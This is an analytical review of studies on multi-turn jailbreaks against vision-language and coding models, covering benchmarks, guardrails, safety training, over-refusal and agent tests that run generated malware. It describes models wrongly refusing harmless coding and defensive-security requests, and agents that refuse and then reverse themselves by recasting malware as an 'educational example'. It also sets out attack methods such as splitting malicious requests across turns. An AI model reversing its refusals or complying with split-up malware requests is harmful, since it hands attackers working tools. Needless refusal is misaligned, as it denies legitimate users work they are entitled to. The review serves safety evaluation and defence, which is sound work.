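Liu and colleagues then added five defences, one at a time, to Qwen3-VL-8B. They call all five guardrails, but only Self-Exam checks finished replies. It prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is harmful. DPP adds a fixed sentence to every message, and AdaShield adds a safety instruction chosen to suit the input. Immune uses a second model to steer the choice of words, and CoT+Agg prompts the model several times to reason step by step, then combines the answers.

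| Defence | Escalation: safety | Escalation: helpfulness | Context switch: safety | Context switch: helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| Self-Exam | 3.16 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 3.62 |
| Immune | 2.46 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| CoT+Agg | 2.54 | 2.71 | 2.66 | 2.76 |
| DPP | 3.74 | 3.57 | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| AdaShield | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 3.64 |

DPP and AdaShield made the model much safer with almost no loss of helpfulness. Liu and colleagues have reservations because both defences hurt the model's performance on the quiz. With DPP, its accuracy on unsafe context-switch conversations fell from 76% to 54%. They think the model had become more cautious without understanding the user any better. The added text, which was meant for ordinary requests, may instead have confused the model when it came with a quiz question. Quiz accuracy also matters less than the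 replies to a company deploying the model.

Scripted conversations cannot test how well these defences work against someone trying to get around them. AdaShield does well in scripted tests, but the adaptive attack MAPA still got past it on most requests, though MAPA was tested on other models.

### Longer scripts

In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of conversation length. They collected 2,000 harmful requests, each with an image, and turned each into four conversations, of two, four, six and eight turns. Language models wrote both sides of these 8,000 conversations using four known jailbreak techniques, such as role play and replacing a sensitive word with a picture. When the scripted assistant refused, the team edited the refusal out.

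The team tested 20 models and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply was safe. Every model had a higher attack success rate at eight turns than for the single request.

| Model | Single request | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 20 | 20.5% | 33.9% | 44.5% | 45.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
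| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

The average rose by 24 percentage points between the single request and four turns, but by only six more between four turns and eight. Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety training gradually has less effect as a conversation goes on. But the single requests were plain, while the conversations used jailbreak techniques and contained an assistant that never refused. Either difference could explain the early rise, even if length had no effect. Within the conversations, attacks worked more often when the harmful intent appeared near the end. This is consistent with fading safeguards, but also with an effect of the assistant's longer record of cooperation by that point.

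The definition of success is also broad. In health, finance and law, a reply counts as unsafe if it doesn't warn the user that it isn't professional advice. Every model failed on more than 65% of the financial questions, probably for this reason in many cases. The 50% average at eight turns therefore includes many missing disclaimers. The figure is also old, since most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and both commercial ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, have successors.

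### The Safety Index

Zhu and colleagues wanted a single number that would penalise models for failing early and for behaving inconsistently. They define the Safety Index as

SI = (1 − Σ *w*ₖ · ASRₖ) × (1 − *σ̄*), with *w*ₖ = e⁻ᵏ ÷ Σ e⁻ᵏ

where ASRₖ is the attack success rate, as a fraction, in conversations of *k* turns, and *k* takes the values 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. To get *σ̄*, they mark each reply to a request as 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe, starting from the shortest conversation in which the attack worked. They take the standard deviation of these marks and average it over all requests. A higher index means a safer model, and the 20 models scored between 0.445 and 0.708.

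The weights fall steeply as conversations get longer, from 70% for a single request to 26% for two turns, 3.5% for four, 0.5% for six and 0.06% for eight. A model that resisted every request up to six turns and gave in to every one at eight would score about 0.999. Its failures would hardly affect the first factor, and they wouldn't affect the second, because a single mark has no spread.

The index is meant for long conversations, but its weights make it mostly a measure of very short ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL 7B have nearly the same index (0.605 and 0.601), although Gemini did better by six to nine points at every conversation length of four or more turns. Zhu and colleagues infer that Gemini's safeguards may be more fragile than they look. The weights are a more likely explanation, since they count Gemini's advantage in longer conversations very little. The success rates at each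 length are more informative than the index.

### A guardrail that reads the whole conversation

Many guardrails check one message or one image at a time, so they would miss the problem with Mia's cake. In *LLaVAShield*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail that reads the full conversation, as a list of turns, along with the safety rules that currently apply. Each image is numbered and attached to the turn in which the user sent it. The guardrail gives separate verdicts on the user and the assistant, names the rule each has broken and explains why.

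To get training data, the team used an attacking model to search for conversations that would make GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL 72B produce harmful replies. The attacker could choose images, generate new ones and go back to try another path. These adaptive attacks produced 756 unsafe conversations, which are now fixed scripts. The team added 2,000 ordinary conversations from an existing collection. With altered copies, the dataset, MMDS, has 4,484 conversations.

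In a separate test on 60 harmful aims, the search succeeded against GPT-4o 98% of the time, against Gemini 2.5 Pro 90% and against GPT-5-mini 52%. The SafeMT scripts succeeded against GPT-4o only about half the time, even at eight turns. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the gap is consistent with scripts understating what a persistent attacker can do.

LLaVAShield did far better than the alternatives on the 330 test conversations. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations a guardrail catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

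| Guardrail or model | User: recall | User: precision | Assistant: recall | Assistant: precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVAShield | 91.8% | 100% | 87.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.6% | 100% | 64.3% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% | 100% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.7% | 100% | 17.1% | 81.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | not tested | not tested | 23.3% | 79.0% |

LLaVAShield missed 14 of 170 harmful users and 16 of 129 harmful assistants, and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 201 assistants. Llama Guard 4, which can also read several turns and images, missed 157 of the 170 harmful users.

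The comparison favoured LLaVAShield, however, because its test and training conversations came from the same search, which often found several routes to the same harmful aim. If the team separated the two sets by conversation and not by aim, some test cases will closely resemble training cases. The ordinary conversations came from a different collection, so a guardrail could learn to tell them from the harmful ones by style or subject. Almost every model in the comparison had near-perfect precision on the user side, which suggests that the safe conversations were easy to recognise.

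Results on VLGuard, an outside test of single images and questions, support this worry. LLaVAShield caught 98.7% of the unsafe cases there, but its precision fell to 83.6%. Together with its accuracy of 86.8%, these figures imply that it flagged about 35% of the safe cases as unsafe. The same calculation gives about 2% for GPT-5-mini, which caught 76.8% of the unsafe cases. A guardrail that stops a third of harmless requests would be unusable in most products. LLaVAShield's false-alarm rate could be lower in ordinary multi-turn use, which VLGuard does not test, but a guardrail like this needs testing on pairs like those in *MTMCS-Bench*.

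Zhu and colleagues had a related problem with their own defence, a small model that reads the conversation, predicts the user's hidden intent and prompts the main model with the relevant rule. The defence lowered attack success for most models, but it made the two Llama models refuse too readily. The small model was trained only on examples from *SafeMT*, in which every conversation hides a harmful request, so it had little chance to learn to recognise harmless users. For the same reason, *SafeMT* can't measure how often the defence would make models refuse harmless requests.

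### Whether the image adds risk

All three projects compared conversations with and without images, and their results appear to conflict. In *MTMCS-Bench*, the GPT and Claude models were generally safer when they could see the image, but several were also less helpful to innocent users, especially in the context-switch design. Smaller open models showed no clear pattern. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger models use the image to recognise risk and are sometimes too cautious as a result.

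When Zhu and colleagues removed the images from *SafeMT*, attack success at eight turns fell by 12 to 20 percentage points for four open models. Huang and colleagues also removed the images from their unsafe conversations and collected new replies. The number of replies with a harmfulness score of 4 or 5 fell from 652 to 411, and the average score fell by 0.375 on a five-point scale.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team put in place of the picture. Without the photo, the question about Mia's slice is about an unknown cake, and no answer can be very dangerous. When a *SafeMT* script has replaced a sensitive word with a picture, removing the picture also makes the request unclear, so a lower success rate doesn't show that the image had weakened the model's safeguards. The comparison in *LLaVAShield* has a further problem, because the original replies came from attacks selected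 for their success. New replies would probably have been somewhat less harmful on average even with the images, and the team didn't check this.

Liu and colleagues rewrote their conversations to work without the picture, which is fairer. But they also instructed the rewriting model to replace colours, positions and specific objects with general categories. The text versions are therefore vaguer about whom or what the user might harm, so they call for less caution.

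A smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides the cleanest comparison. It used MM-SafetyBench, a set of single questions with images, and replaced each image with a detailed description, so the information stayed roughly the same. All the open models they tested except Llama 3.2 90B were safer with the description. This is reasonable evidence that images weakened the safeguards of open models from 2024 and 2025, at least for single questions. But attackers don't necessarily need images. In the adaptive experiments, switching between text and other forms brought no gain, since an attacker who can't use a picture will write a different attack.

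### Training against an attacker that reacts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, argue that fixed scripts are a poor way to train models as well as to test them. They first trained small versions of Qwen2.5-VL on about 13,000 conversations with safe and helpful replies. Then they used reinforcement learning with a second model as a tutor, which scored each reply and wrote the next attack in response to it. The model was rewarded for whole conversations according to

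*R* = *λ* · (lowest reply score) + (1 − *λ*) · (average reply score)

with reply scores between 0 and 1. If nine replies score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the average is still 0.9, but with *λ* = 0.5 the reward is only 0.45. One bad reply is therefore expensive, however good the others are.

On *SafeMT*, the Safety Index of the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.4956 to 0.8122. Attack success fell at every length:

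| | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 25.6% | 41.9% | 38.4% | 33.5% |
| After training | 6.2% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 20.8% |

The reduction was about three-quarters at two turns but well under half at eight, and the index gives the eight-turn result almost no weight. Training made the model much safer, but longer scripts still make it easier to jailbreak. Hu and colleagues call *SafeMT* an independent test, though both projects took some of their harmful requests from the same public collection, JailBreakV.

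On the team's own multi-turn benchmark, the share of conversations that passed for safety rose from 12.6% to 55.6% for the 3B model and from 24.7% to 64.9% for the 7B model. A pass required near-perfect scores, and the judge took points off for refusals that lectured the user or offered no alternative, so part of this gain could come from more polite or helpful refusals. That can't explain the whole gain, because the estimated chance of getting through ten turns without a reply that the judge scored as harmful also rose, from 9% to 80%.

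When the team replaced the reacting tutor's attacks with fixed follow-up messages, the 3B model's safety pass rate fell by only 4.5 percentage points. Ordinary training on multi-turn examples, before any reinforcement learning, had already brought the rate to 41.6%, compared with 21.8% for the same kind of training on single-turn examples. Most of the benefit came from practising on multi-turn conversations, which scripts can provide.

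Hu and colleagues report no overall loss of helpfulness. On *SafeMT*, the helpfulness score rose from 18.5 to 43.9. But their judge counts a good refusal as helpful when the request is harmful, and every request in *SafeMT* is harmful, so this score mainly reflects how well the model refuses. On VLSBench, a single-turn safety test, the first stage of training lowered the helpfulness of both models by about four points, and reinforcement learning then more than made up the loss. Testing the trained model on the safe halves of paired conversations would show much more clearly whether it refuses innocent users.

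The gains may also be smaller on newer models. The method raised the safety pass rate by 40 points on Qwen2.5-VL 7B but by 14 points on its successor, Qwen3-VL 8B.

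## Multi-turn requests for malicious code

Researchers also use scripted conversations to test whether a model will write malicious software over several turns. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) found that models refused far less often when a conversation split a malicious program into smaller requests. But many of those requests are ordinary programming tasks, so it is unclear when the model should have refused.

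### Thirteen kinds of malicious software

*MoCHA* covers 13 categories of malicious code, including ransomware, spyware and keyloggers. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the prompts in three forms: 1,821 direct requests, 5,430 single-turn jailbreaks and 3,601 conversations. Each conversation splits one malicious request into at most five smaller ones, and about half of the conversations also use jailbreak wording, such as a cover story.

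The first of two 200-prompt test sets samples the categories broadly. The second covers only logic bombs, malicious code that stays dormant until something triggers it. The training data has no examples of logic bombs. The judge combined searches for refusal phrases and for code with a language model's assessment. Any help counted as a failure to refuse, even a partial answer or an explanation. The team did not run the code.

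The 20 models refused between 2.5% and 54.5% of the prompts, averaged over both sets. Amazon's Nova Pro refused the most, and GPT-4o refused 33.3%. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45.0 percentage points lower for conversations than for single-turn prompts. The drop was 54.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model made for programming.

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. If a test set has the same proportion of conversations as the whole collection, about 66 of its 200 items are conversations, which is enough to detect a 45-point drop. Jailbreak wording is also unlikely to explain the differences, since Zhou and colleagues describe the single-turn prompts in this comparison as jailbreaks too.

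The presence of code in the conversation may explain some of the fall in refusals. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, including RMCBench, which uses only single messages. Models refused 40.4% of RMCBench's requests to write code from a description, but only 11.5% of those that supplied code to work on. By the second turn of a *MoCHA* conversation, the model usually has its own earlier code to work on. Putting that code and the next request into a single message would show how much the turns themselves matter.

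Nearly all the models date from 2024 and have successors, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how current products behave. The general weakness has persisted, however. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that all seven tool-using agents it tested refused less often when harmful tasks were split up.

### Fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues first tried adding a safety instruction to the prompt. It raised the refusal rate of one small Qwen model by 14 points, but had little effect on most of the others and made two refuse less.

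Further training worked better. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained nine open models on 10,084 malicious prompts, mixed with about 10,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the models' ability to program. The table shows the average results for the nine models.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *MoCHA*, broad sample: refused | 27.5% | 55.2% |
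| *MoCHA*, logic bombs: refused | 17.1% | 40.0% |
| RMCBench: refused | 29.8% | 51.6% |
| MaliciousGPT: refused | 58.5% | 83.7% |
| AdvBench, coding requests: refused | 98.4% | 100% |
| HarmBench, coding requests: refused | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary coding problems: solved | 63.1% | 62.2% |

After training, the models refused much more often and lost little coding ability. Eight of the nine solved slightly fewer ordinary problems, losing at most 3.9 points, and one improved. Training also helped with logic bombs, but the model that wrote the training prompts also wrote those prompts, following the same instructions, so they are more familiar than a real attacker's would be.

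The paper's headline result for outside test sets is an average gain of 32.4 points on MaliciousGPT, but this figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. The nine models' gains add up to 226.7 points, so the average is 25.2. Dividing by seven instead of nine gives 32.4. The average gains for the other three outside test sets have the same problem.

The training's effect on multi-turn attacks is harder to judge because all four outside test sets use single-turn prompts. The *MoCHA* results after training combine single-turn prompts and multi-turn conversations, so the models could have improved mostly on the easier single-turn prompts.

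The tests also don't measure over-refusal. The ordinary coding problems have nothing to do with security, so a model could refuse every question about computer viruses and keep its score. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tests a different training method and does measure over-refusal, which fell from an average of 10.5% to 2.7% across five code models. Harmful compliance fell too.

### At which turn should a model refuse?

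Zhou and colleagues think a model should step in only once the malicious intent is clear, and they publish two conversations in which a fine-tuned model does this. In one, it answers the first two requests and refuses the last two. In the other, it answers the first three and refuses the fourth.

The first of these conversations could count as a complete success because the model eventually refused, as a 50% refusal rate because it refused two of the four messages, or as a complete failure because it wrote code meant to become part of a malicious program. Zhou and colleagues do not specify which rule produced their refusal rates. They instructed their judge to treat any assistance as a violation, which suggests the strictest rule, but they present both conversations as good behaviour.

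The scoring rule could change the result completely. Under the strictest rule, a model passes only if it refuses the first message, even if that message is harmless. A model that refused every request mentioning files or networks would score well but be useless to programmers. If one refusal at any point in the conversation is enough, a model can write most of a malicious program and still pass.

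Suppose one in 10,000 users who send a certain series of programming requests is an attacker, and attackers are 100 times as likely as honest users to send the next message. After that message, the chance that the user is an attacker is still about 1%. A model that refuses at this point turns away roughly 99 honest users for each attacker it stops. It should wait for stronger evidence unless the next piece of code would be very dangerous.

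*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined models' internal activations and found that harmful conversations were harder to distinguish from harmless ones in early turns than in later ones. A likely reason is that later messages are more explicit. Removing the earlier messages also generally made the distinction harder, so the conversation history contains useful evidence, even if the model doesn't act on it.

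If a model waits to refuse, the attacker keeps the code from the earlier turns. If the last piece is easy, a weaker model without safeguards can write it, as in the two-model attacks that Brown and colleagues studied. A late refusal helps much more when the missing piece is difficult. An early refusal may not achieve much either. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a study of conversations in which users clarify what they want, found that a firm refusal at the first turn did not make the rest of the conversation safer.

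*MoCHA* already has part of what a better score would need, because it labels each message with the risk of the conversation up to that point, on a four-step scale from benign to malicious. A test could penalise refusals at the benign end and answers at the malicious end. However, DeepSeek-R1's instructions required only that each conversation have at least two different labels, not that the last be "malicious", so some conversations may never reach a point where refusal is clearly right. The team checked by hand that every test item had malicious intent, but the model being tested receives only the messages, which may not make that intent clear.

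*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes a test that scores individual turns in this way. People labelled each turn with one of four levels of harm, and refusing a turn at either of the two lowest levels counts as over-refusal. The test has 60 single-turn and 40 multi-turn conversations for each category of harm, and every multi-turn conversation includes at least one harmful turn.

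Judging the replies is still difficult. When three people sorted replies into six kinds of behaviour, their agreement was only 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.8 when the developer merged outright refusals with replies that steer the user towards something else. A rate that depends on telling those two apart would be unreliable.

### A working weapon or security knowledge

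Another approach is to distinguish requests for working code from requests for explanations. A program that steals passwords is ready to use, while someone who has only an explanation of how such programs work must still write one. Defenders also need the explanation. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) argue that tests should separate these requests, because a single refusal rate can't distinguish a model that writes malware but won't discuss it from one that discusses malware but won't write it.

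They gave 3,133 prompts from four public test sets to five AI models from different companies. Each model labelled a prompt "code" if it asked for software that could run, and "knowledge" if it asked for information in ordinary language. Each prompt got the label that most of the models chose. After some cleaning, this produced a bank of 1,554 requests for malicious code and a comparison set of 388 requests for knowledge.

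To measure how consistently the models applied the labels, Young and Moody used Fleiss' kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement was 0.876, where 1 is perfect, on the 2,488 prompts for which all five models gave a valid label. It was lower, at 0.775, for CySecBench, the source with the most borderline prompts.

For RMCBench, kappa was almost zero, although the majority labelled every prompt "code". This is a known effect of how kappa corrects for chance agreement. If judges choose "code" 99% of the time, they will agree on about 98% of prompts by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa down to zero.

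*Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) later extended the bank to 6,675 prompts and used a new panel of judges. The two panels agreed on 94.45% of the prompts that both labeled. Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both panels, although the abstract describes them as having no judge in common. The other four judges changed, so the agreement is still good evidence that different models can apply the rule consistently.

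The judges' agreement doesn't show that the line between "knowledge" and "code" is in the right place for safety. They all had the same instructions, which define the labels by the form of the output, not its potential harm. A detailed plan for a violent crime is therefore "knowledge", while a request for a crude program that barely works is "code". The judges' labels also weren't compared with human labels.

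Young and Moody report that, in unpublished tests, 13 coding models refused nearly all the knowledge requests but fewer of the code requests, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Part of this difference may come from the choice of prompts. All 388 knowledge requests come from AdvBench, which also covers fraud, weapons and disinformation, while most of the code requests come from elsewhere. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models refused 98.4% of AdvBench's coding requests before any extra training, compared with 29.8% of RMCBench's. Models may therefore refuse AdvBench prompts readily whether they ask for knowledge or code. Comparing refusal rates on only the bank's AdvBench prompts, which include 129 requests for code, would help to settle this.

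Separating requests for code from requests for knowledge also doesn't help much with decomposition. When a coding task is split across messages, nearly all of them ask for code, including the harmless ones, so the label can't be used to find the turn at which the project becomes malicious. The bank contains only single-turn prompts, and Young and Moody acknowledge that a request for knowledge could become a request for code over a multi-turn conversation.

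*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the task the same and varies the user's apparent intent, with benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. This tests whether a model responds to the purpose of a request, although a real attacker can lie about their purpose.

### When defenders ask

Honest users already face this problem. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 single-turn requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, if evasive or very general answers count as refusals. They refused 30.5% of the requests that used words associated with attacks, such as "exploit," and 11.2% of the rest.

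Models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. Part of the difference may be because users mentioned authorisation more often when their request was sensitive. But when the team removed the mention from the requests that had one, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the mention itself probably made refusal more likely.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat claims of authorisation as a jailbreak technique. *MoCHA*'s training data could strengthen this tendency, because its jailbreaks include appeals to authority and claims of academic research. Its harmless examples are general programming tasks, which would give a model little practice in recognising a real defender.

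### The same work without an attacker

Spreading work over several turns also causes problems when nobody has bad intentions. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) turned each of 792 ordinary programming tasks from a single request into three conversations of three turns. In the expansion conversation the user adds features one at a time, in the editing conversation they change earlier instructions, and in the refactoring conversation they ask for the code to be reorganised. The final program has to meet the same requirements as the single request, so the team could run the same correctness and security tests on the single-turn and multi-turn programs.

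The table gives the percentage of programs that passed both kinds of test. Aider is software that lets a model work as a coding agent.

| Model | Single request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring | Multi-turn average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5 with Aider | 53.0 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 35.8 |
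| GPT-4o | 42.7 | 26.7 | 29.4 | 35.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 27.2 | 22.4 | 24.3 | 26.2 | 24.3 |

The abstract reports a consistent drop of 20 to 27 points, but for the best models that range applies only to the expansion tasks, and GPT-5 without an agent lost less even on those. Averaged over all three kinds of conversation, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 each lost about 12 points. The measured drop on expansion tasks may also be too large, because the team joined the code from all three turns before testing it, which could cause errors if a model had rewritten the whole program each time.

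Most of the lost programs stopped working, rather than still working but becoming insecure. For Claude Opus 4, the share of programs that worked but were insecure hardly changed, from 12.7% for single requests to an average of 13.1% for conversations. But fewer programs worked, so the insecure share of working programs rose from about 20% to 25%.

Models seem to have trouble combining related instructions from different turns, and length alone doesn't explain the losses. When Rawal and colleagues put two unrelated tasks before the real one, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58%, about the same as for a single request (56.8%), but it scored only 38.7% on expansion tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found a similar problem across a wider range of tasks, with average performance falling from 90% to 65% when the instructions were split across turns.

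Asking for secure code helps only a little. Adding a description of the relevant security risk to the last message raised o4-mini's score on expansion tasks from 30.6% to 35.5%, still far below the 49.4% it scored with a single request. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found that security got worse in 28.6% of cases when GPT-4o repeatedly revised code with explicit instructions to make it more secure.

### What this means for blaming jailbreaks

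Ordinary revision can introduce the same security flaws as a multi-turn attack, so insecure code at the end of an attack can't all be attributed to the attack without comparison to a harmless conversation of the same kind. Young and Moody note that research on code security often confuses whether a model refuses to write malware with whether its ordinary code is safe.

*MoCHA* measures refusals, so this doesn't directly undermine its main result. But a model that can't combine instructions well enough to write a correct program may also fail to detect what the program is for. However, the two models with large falls in refusals had quite different losses on harmless work. GPT-4o's rate of correct and secure programs fell by 12.1 points, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's by only 2.9. Qwen started from a lower rate, but a general difficulty with conversations doesn't easily explain its 54.1-point fall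 in refusals.

The results on harmless tasks also suggest that the fall in refusals overstates what an attacker gains. Suppose a model refuses 60% of malicious requests made in one message and 15% of those made over several turns. The share it answers rises by 45 points, from 40% to 85%. In Rawal and colleagues' tests, about 52% of GPT-4o's programs worked after a single request and 42% after a conversation. If malicious programs followed the same pattern, the attacker's chance of getting a working one would rise from about 21% to about 35%. That is still a substantial gain, but measuring it requires tests that run the code.

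Spreading a task over several turns can also make a model refuse more often. No model refused any of Rawal and colleagues' tasks as a single request, but in editing and expansion conversations Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of them and OpenAI's o3 refused 0.8%. All of these refusals were mistakes. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a restricted version of a function and then refused to extend it, although it had completed the equivalent task when asked in one message.

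## Tests that run the code an agent writes

Zhou and colleagues judged malicious code by reading it, so a program that would have crashed at once could still count as a successful attack. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, ran the programs. Their test, JAWS-Bench, gives a code agent one malicious request and lets it work alone in a folder. Judges then check whether the result is harmful and whether it runs. On average, fewer than half of the harmful programs ran.

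### From compliance to running code

Let *S* be the set of requests in the test. *C* is the set with which the agent complied, *H* the set for which it produced something harmful, *P* the set for which the code parses (it follows the grammar of its programming language), and *R* the set for which the program runs to the end without an error. JAWS-Bench reports four rates:

compliance rate = |*C*| ÷ |*S*|

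attack success rate = |*C* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*S*|

syntax-error-free rate = |*C* ∩ *H* ∩ *P*| ÷ |*S*|

runtime-error-free rate = |*C* ∩ *H* ∩ *P* ∩ *R*| ÷ |*S*|

The bars mean "the number of requests in" and ∩ means "and also". Each rate includes all the earlier conditions and has the same denominator, so the rates cannot rise from one stage to the next.

GPT-4.1 complied with requests for 174 of 180 malicious multi-file projects (96.7%) and produced a harmful result on 163 (90.6%). The code parsed in 144 cases (80.0%) and ran in 79 (43.9%). The attacker's success rate on the same runs would therefore be 97% if a test counted only refusals, but 44% if it required the code to run.

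Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the first two stages by reading the agent's files. A second judge, itself an agent, handled the last two in an isolated container, where it could read and run the files but not change them. When the researchers checked 100 results by hand, they disagreed with Claude on three. They found no mistakes in 50 verdicts about whether code ran, though with a sample that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Young and Moody note that none of the 13 test sets they reviewed, including JAWS-Bench, reports a chance-corrected measure of agreement, such as Fleiss' kappa, for its refusal labels.

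### An empty folder, one file, many files

JAWS-Bench has three starting conditions, which Saha and colleagues present as representing attackers of increasing skill. In the first, the folder is empty and the agent has to write a whole program from one of 182 written requests. In the second, the folder holds one of 100 malicious files with a piece missing, and the agent has to fill the gap. In the third, the folder holds one of the 180 multi-file projects with one function removed. The 182 requests and 100 files come from RMCBench. The table gives the averages across models.

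| Starting folder | Complied | Harmful | Parses | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% |
| One file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Many files | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

The empty-folder averages include a seventh, smaller model that the other two rows leave out. Without it, the averages are 56.2% for compliance and 28.1% for running code, so giving the agent a project to finish raised compliance by about 28 points but running code by only three. The effect on running code differed a lot between models. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 19.4% to 43.9%, while Mistral Large's fell from 41.2% to 23.1%.

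Saha and colleagues suggest that agents comply more when there are files because filling a gap looks like ordinary code completion. That fits the lower refusal rates for RMCBench prompts that supply code. But some of the pattern comes from the scoring rules. In both conditions with files, the judge is instructed to count any completed code as harmful, even if the new piece is innocuous, because it completes a malicious program. This rule is defensible, but it means that almost any compliance counts as harmful. The judge is also told to treat an unfilled gap as a refusal, so an agent that tries and fails to edit the file will look safe. Saha and colleagues think such failures, rather than safer behaviour, explain some of the lower rates for the Llama and Mistral models.

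It is also unclear how much the attacker gains in the multi-file condition. Saha and colleagues had an uncensored language model write each project in full, from the same requests they used for the empty folder. They then kept only the projects that passed static analysis, a malware-checking service and a manual review, and removed one function from each. An attacker who starts from such a project already has a model that will write all of it. The results are therefore weak evidence that agents give this attacker anything new, though they are good evidence that agents don't recognise a malicious project. Subtracting what the attacker could do alone, as Brown and colleagues do, would help measure the gain.

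The wording of the request, like the files, affected how often attacks succeeded. Among the empty-folder requests, the average attack success rate was 44.8% for those that name the attack openly and 70.7% for those that only describe what the program should do. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 15.0% and 49.0%. For OpenAI's o1, the paper gives two figures for the second kind of request, 64.7% and 26.5%, and uses the lower one in its overall averages. It reports a 3.45-fold increase for o1, but the actual increase is therefore probably closer to 1.4-fold.

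### Why single-file programs rarely ran

In the single-file condition, agents complied 78% of the time, but only 4% of the attempts ended in a harmful program that ran, and no model got above 8%. This was partly because agents had trouble editing the file. The agent has to find the marker for the missing piece and replace it exactly, and at least one such edit failed in roughly half of the runs. In about 11% of runs, the problem was still unresolved at the end.

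The judge called the output harmful in 71% of the attempts, but the rate fell to 26% at parsing and 4% at running, so failed edits can't be the main reason. Saha and colleagues blame partial edits, missing imports (code that the program needs from elsewhere) and missing entry points (where a program starts). A single file may depend on things that nobody supplied, whereas the multi-file projects came with supporting modules and build instructions, and an agent in an empty folder can write whatever it needs.

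So the 4% probably has more to do with the files than with any caution by the agents. Running the complete original files, without the gaps, would show how many of them could have worked.

### Refusals that an agent reverses

Saha and colleagues also compared each model working as an agent with the same model answering directly in text. They used the 80 requests that name the attack openly. The table shows the attack success rates.

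| Model | Model alone | Inside an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 15.0% |
| o1 | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3% | 26.3% |
| Mistral Large | 32.4% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 72.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a 1.6-fold increase, is the average of the seven ratios. The average rate rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, a factor of 1.4. Three of the rates for models alone don't correspond to a whole number of requests out of 80, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same requests.

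GPT-4.1 is the exception, apparently because it often stopped to request clarification. The test was fully automatic, so nobody answered and it never wrote the files. According to Saha and colleagues, it still agreed to help in about 35% of cases, much as before, so the agent does not seem to have made it safer.

For the other models, Saha and colleagues point to what happens between the agent's steps. In their logs, the model first refuses. The agent software, running without a person, then prompts it to continue. The model plans to present the program it refused to write as an educational example, and over the following steps it expands that example into a working program.

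All of this happens within a single turn, because the attacker has sent only one message. To the model, though, the automatic message is much like one from a user who keeps pressing after a refusal. If this explanation is right, the weakness is partly in the agent software, and ending the run at the first clear refusal would remove it. Counting how many attacks then stop succeeding would test the explanation. The example that Saha and colleagues publish comes from GPT-4.1, the only model whose success rate fell, so it can't show how much of the increase in the other models comes from reversals.

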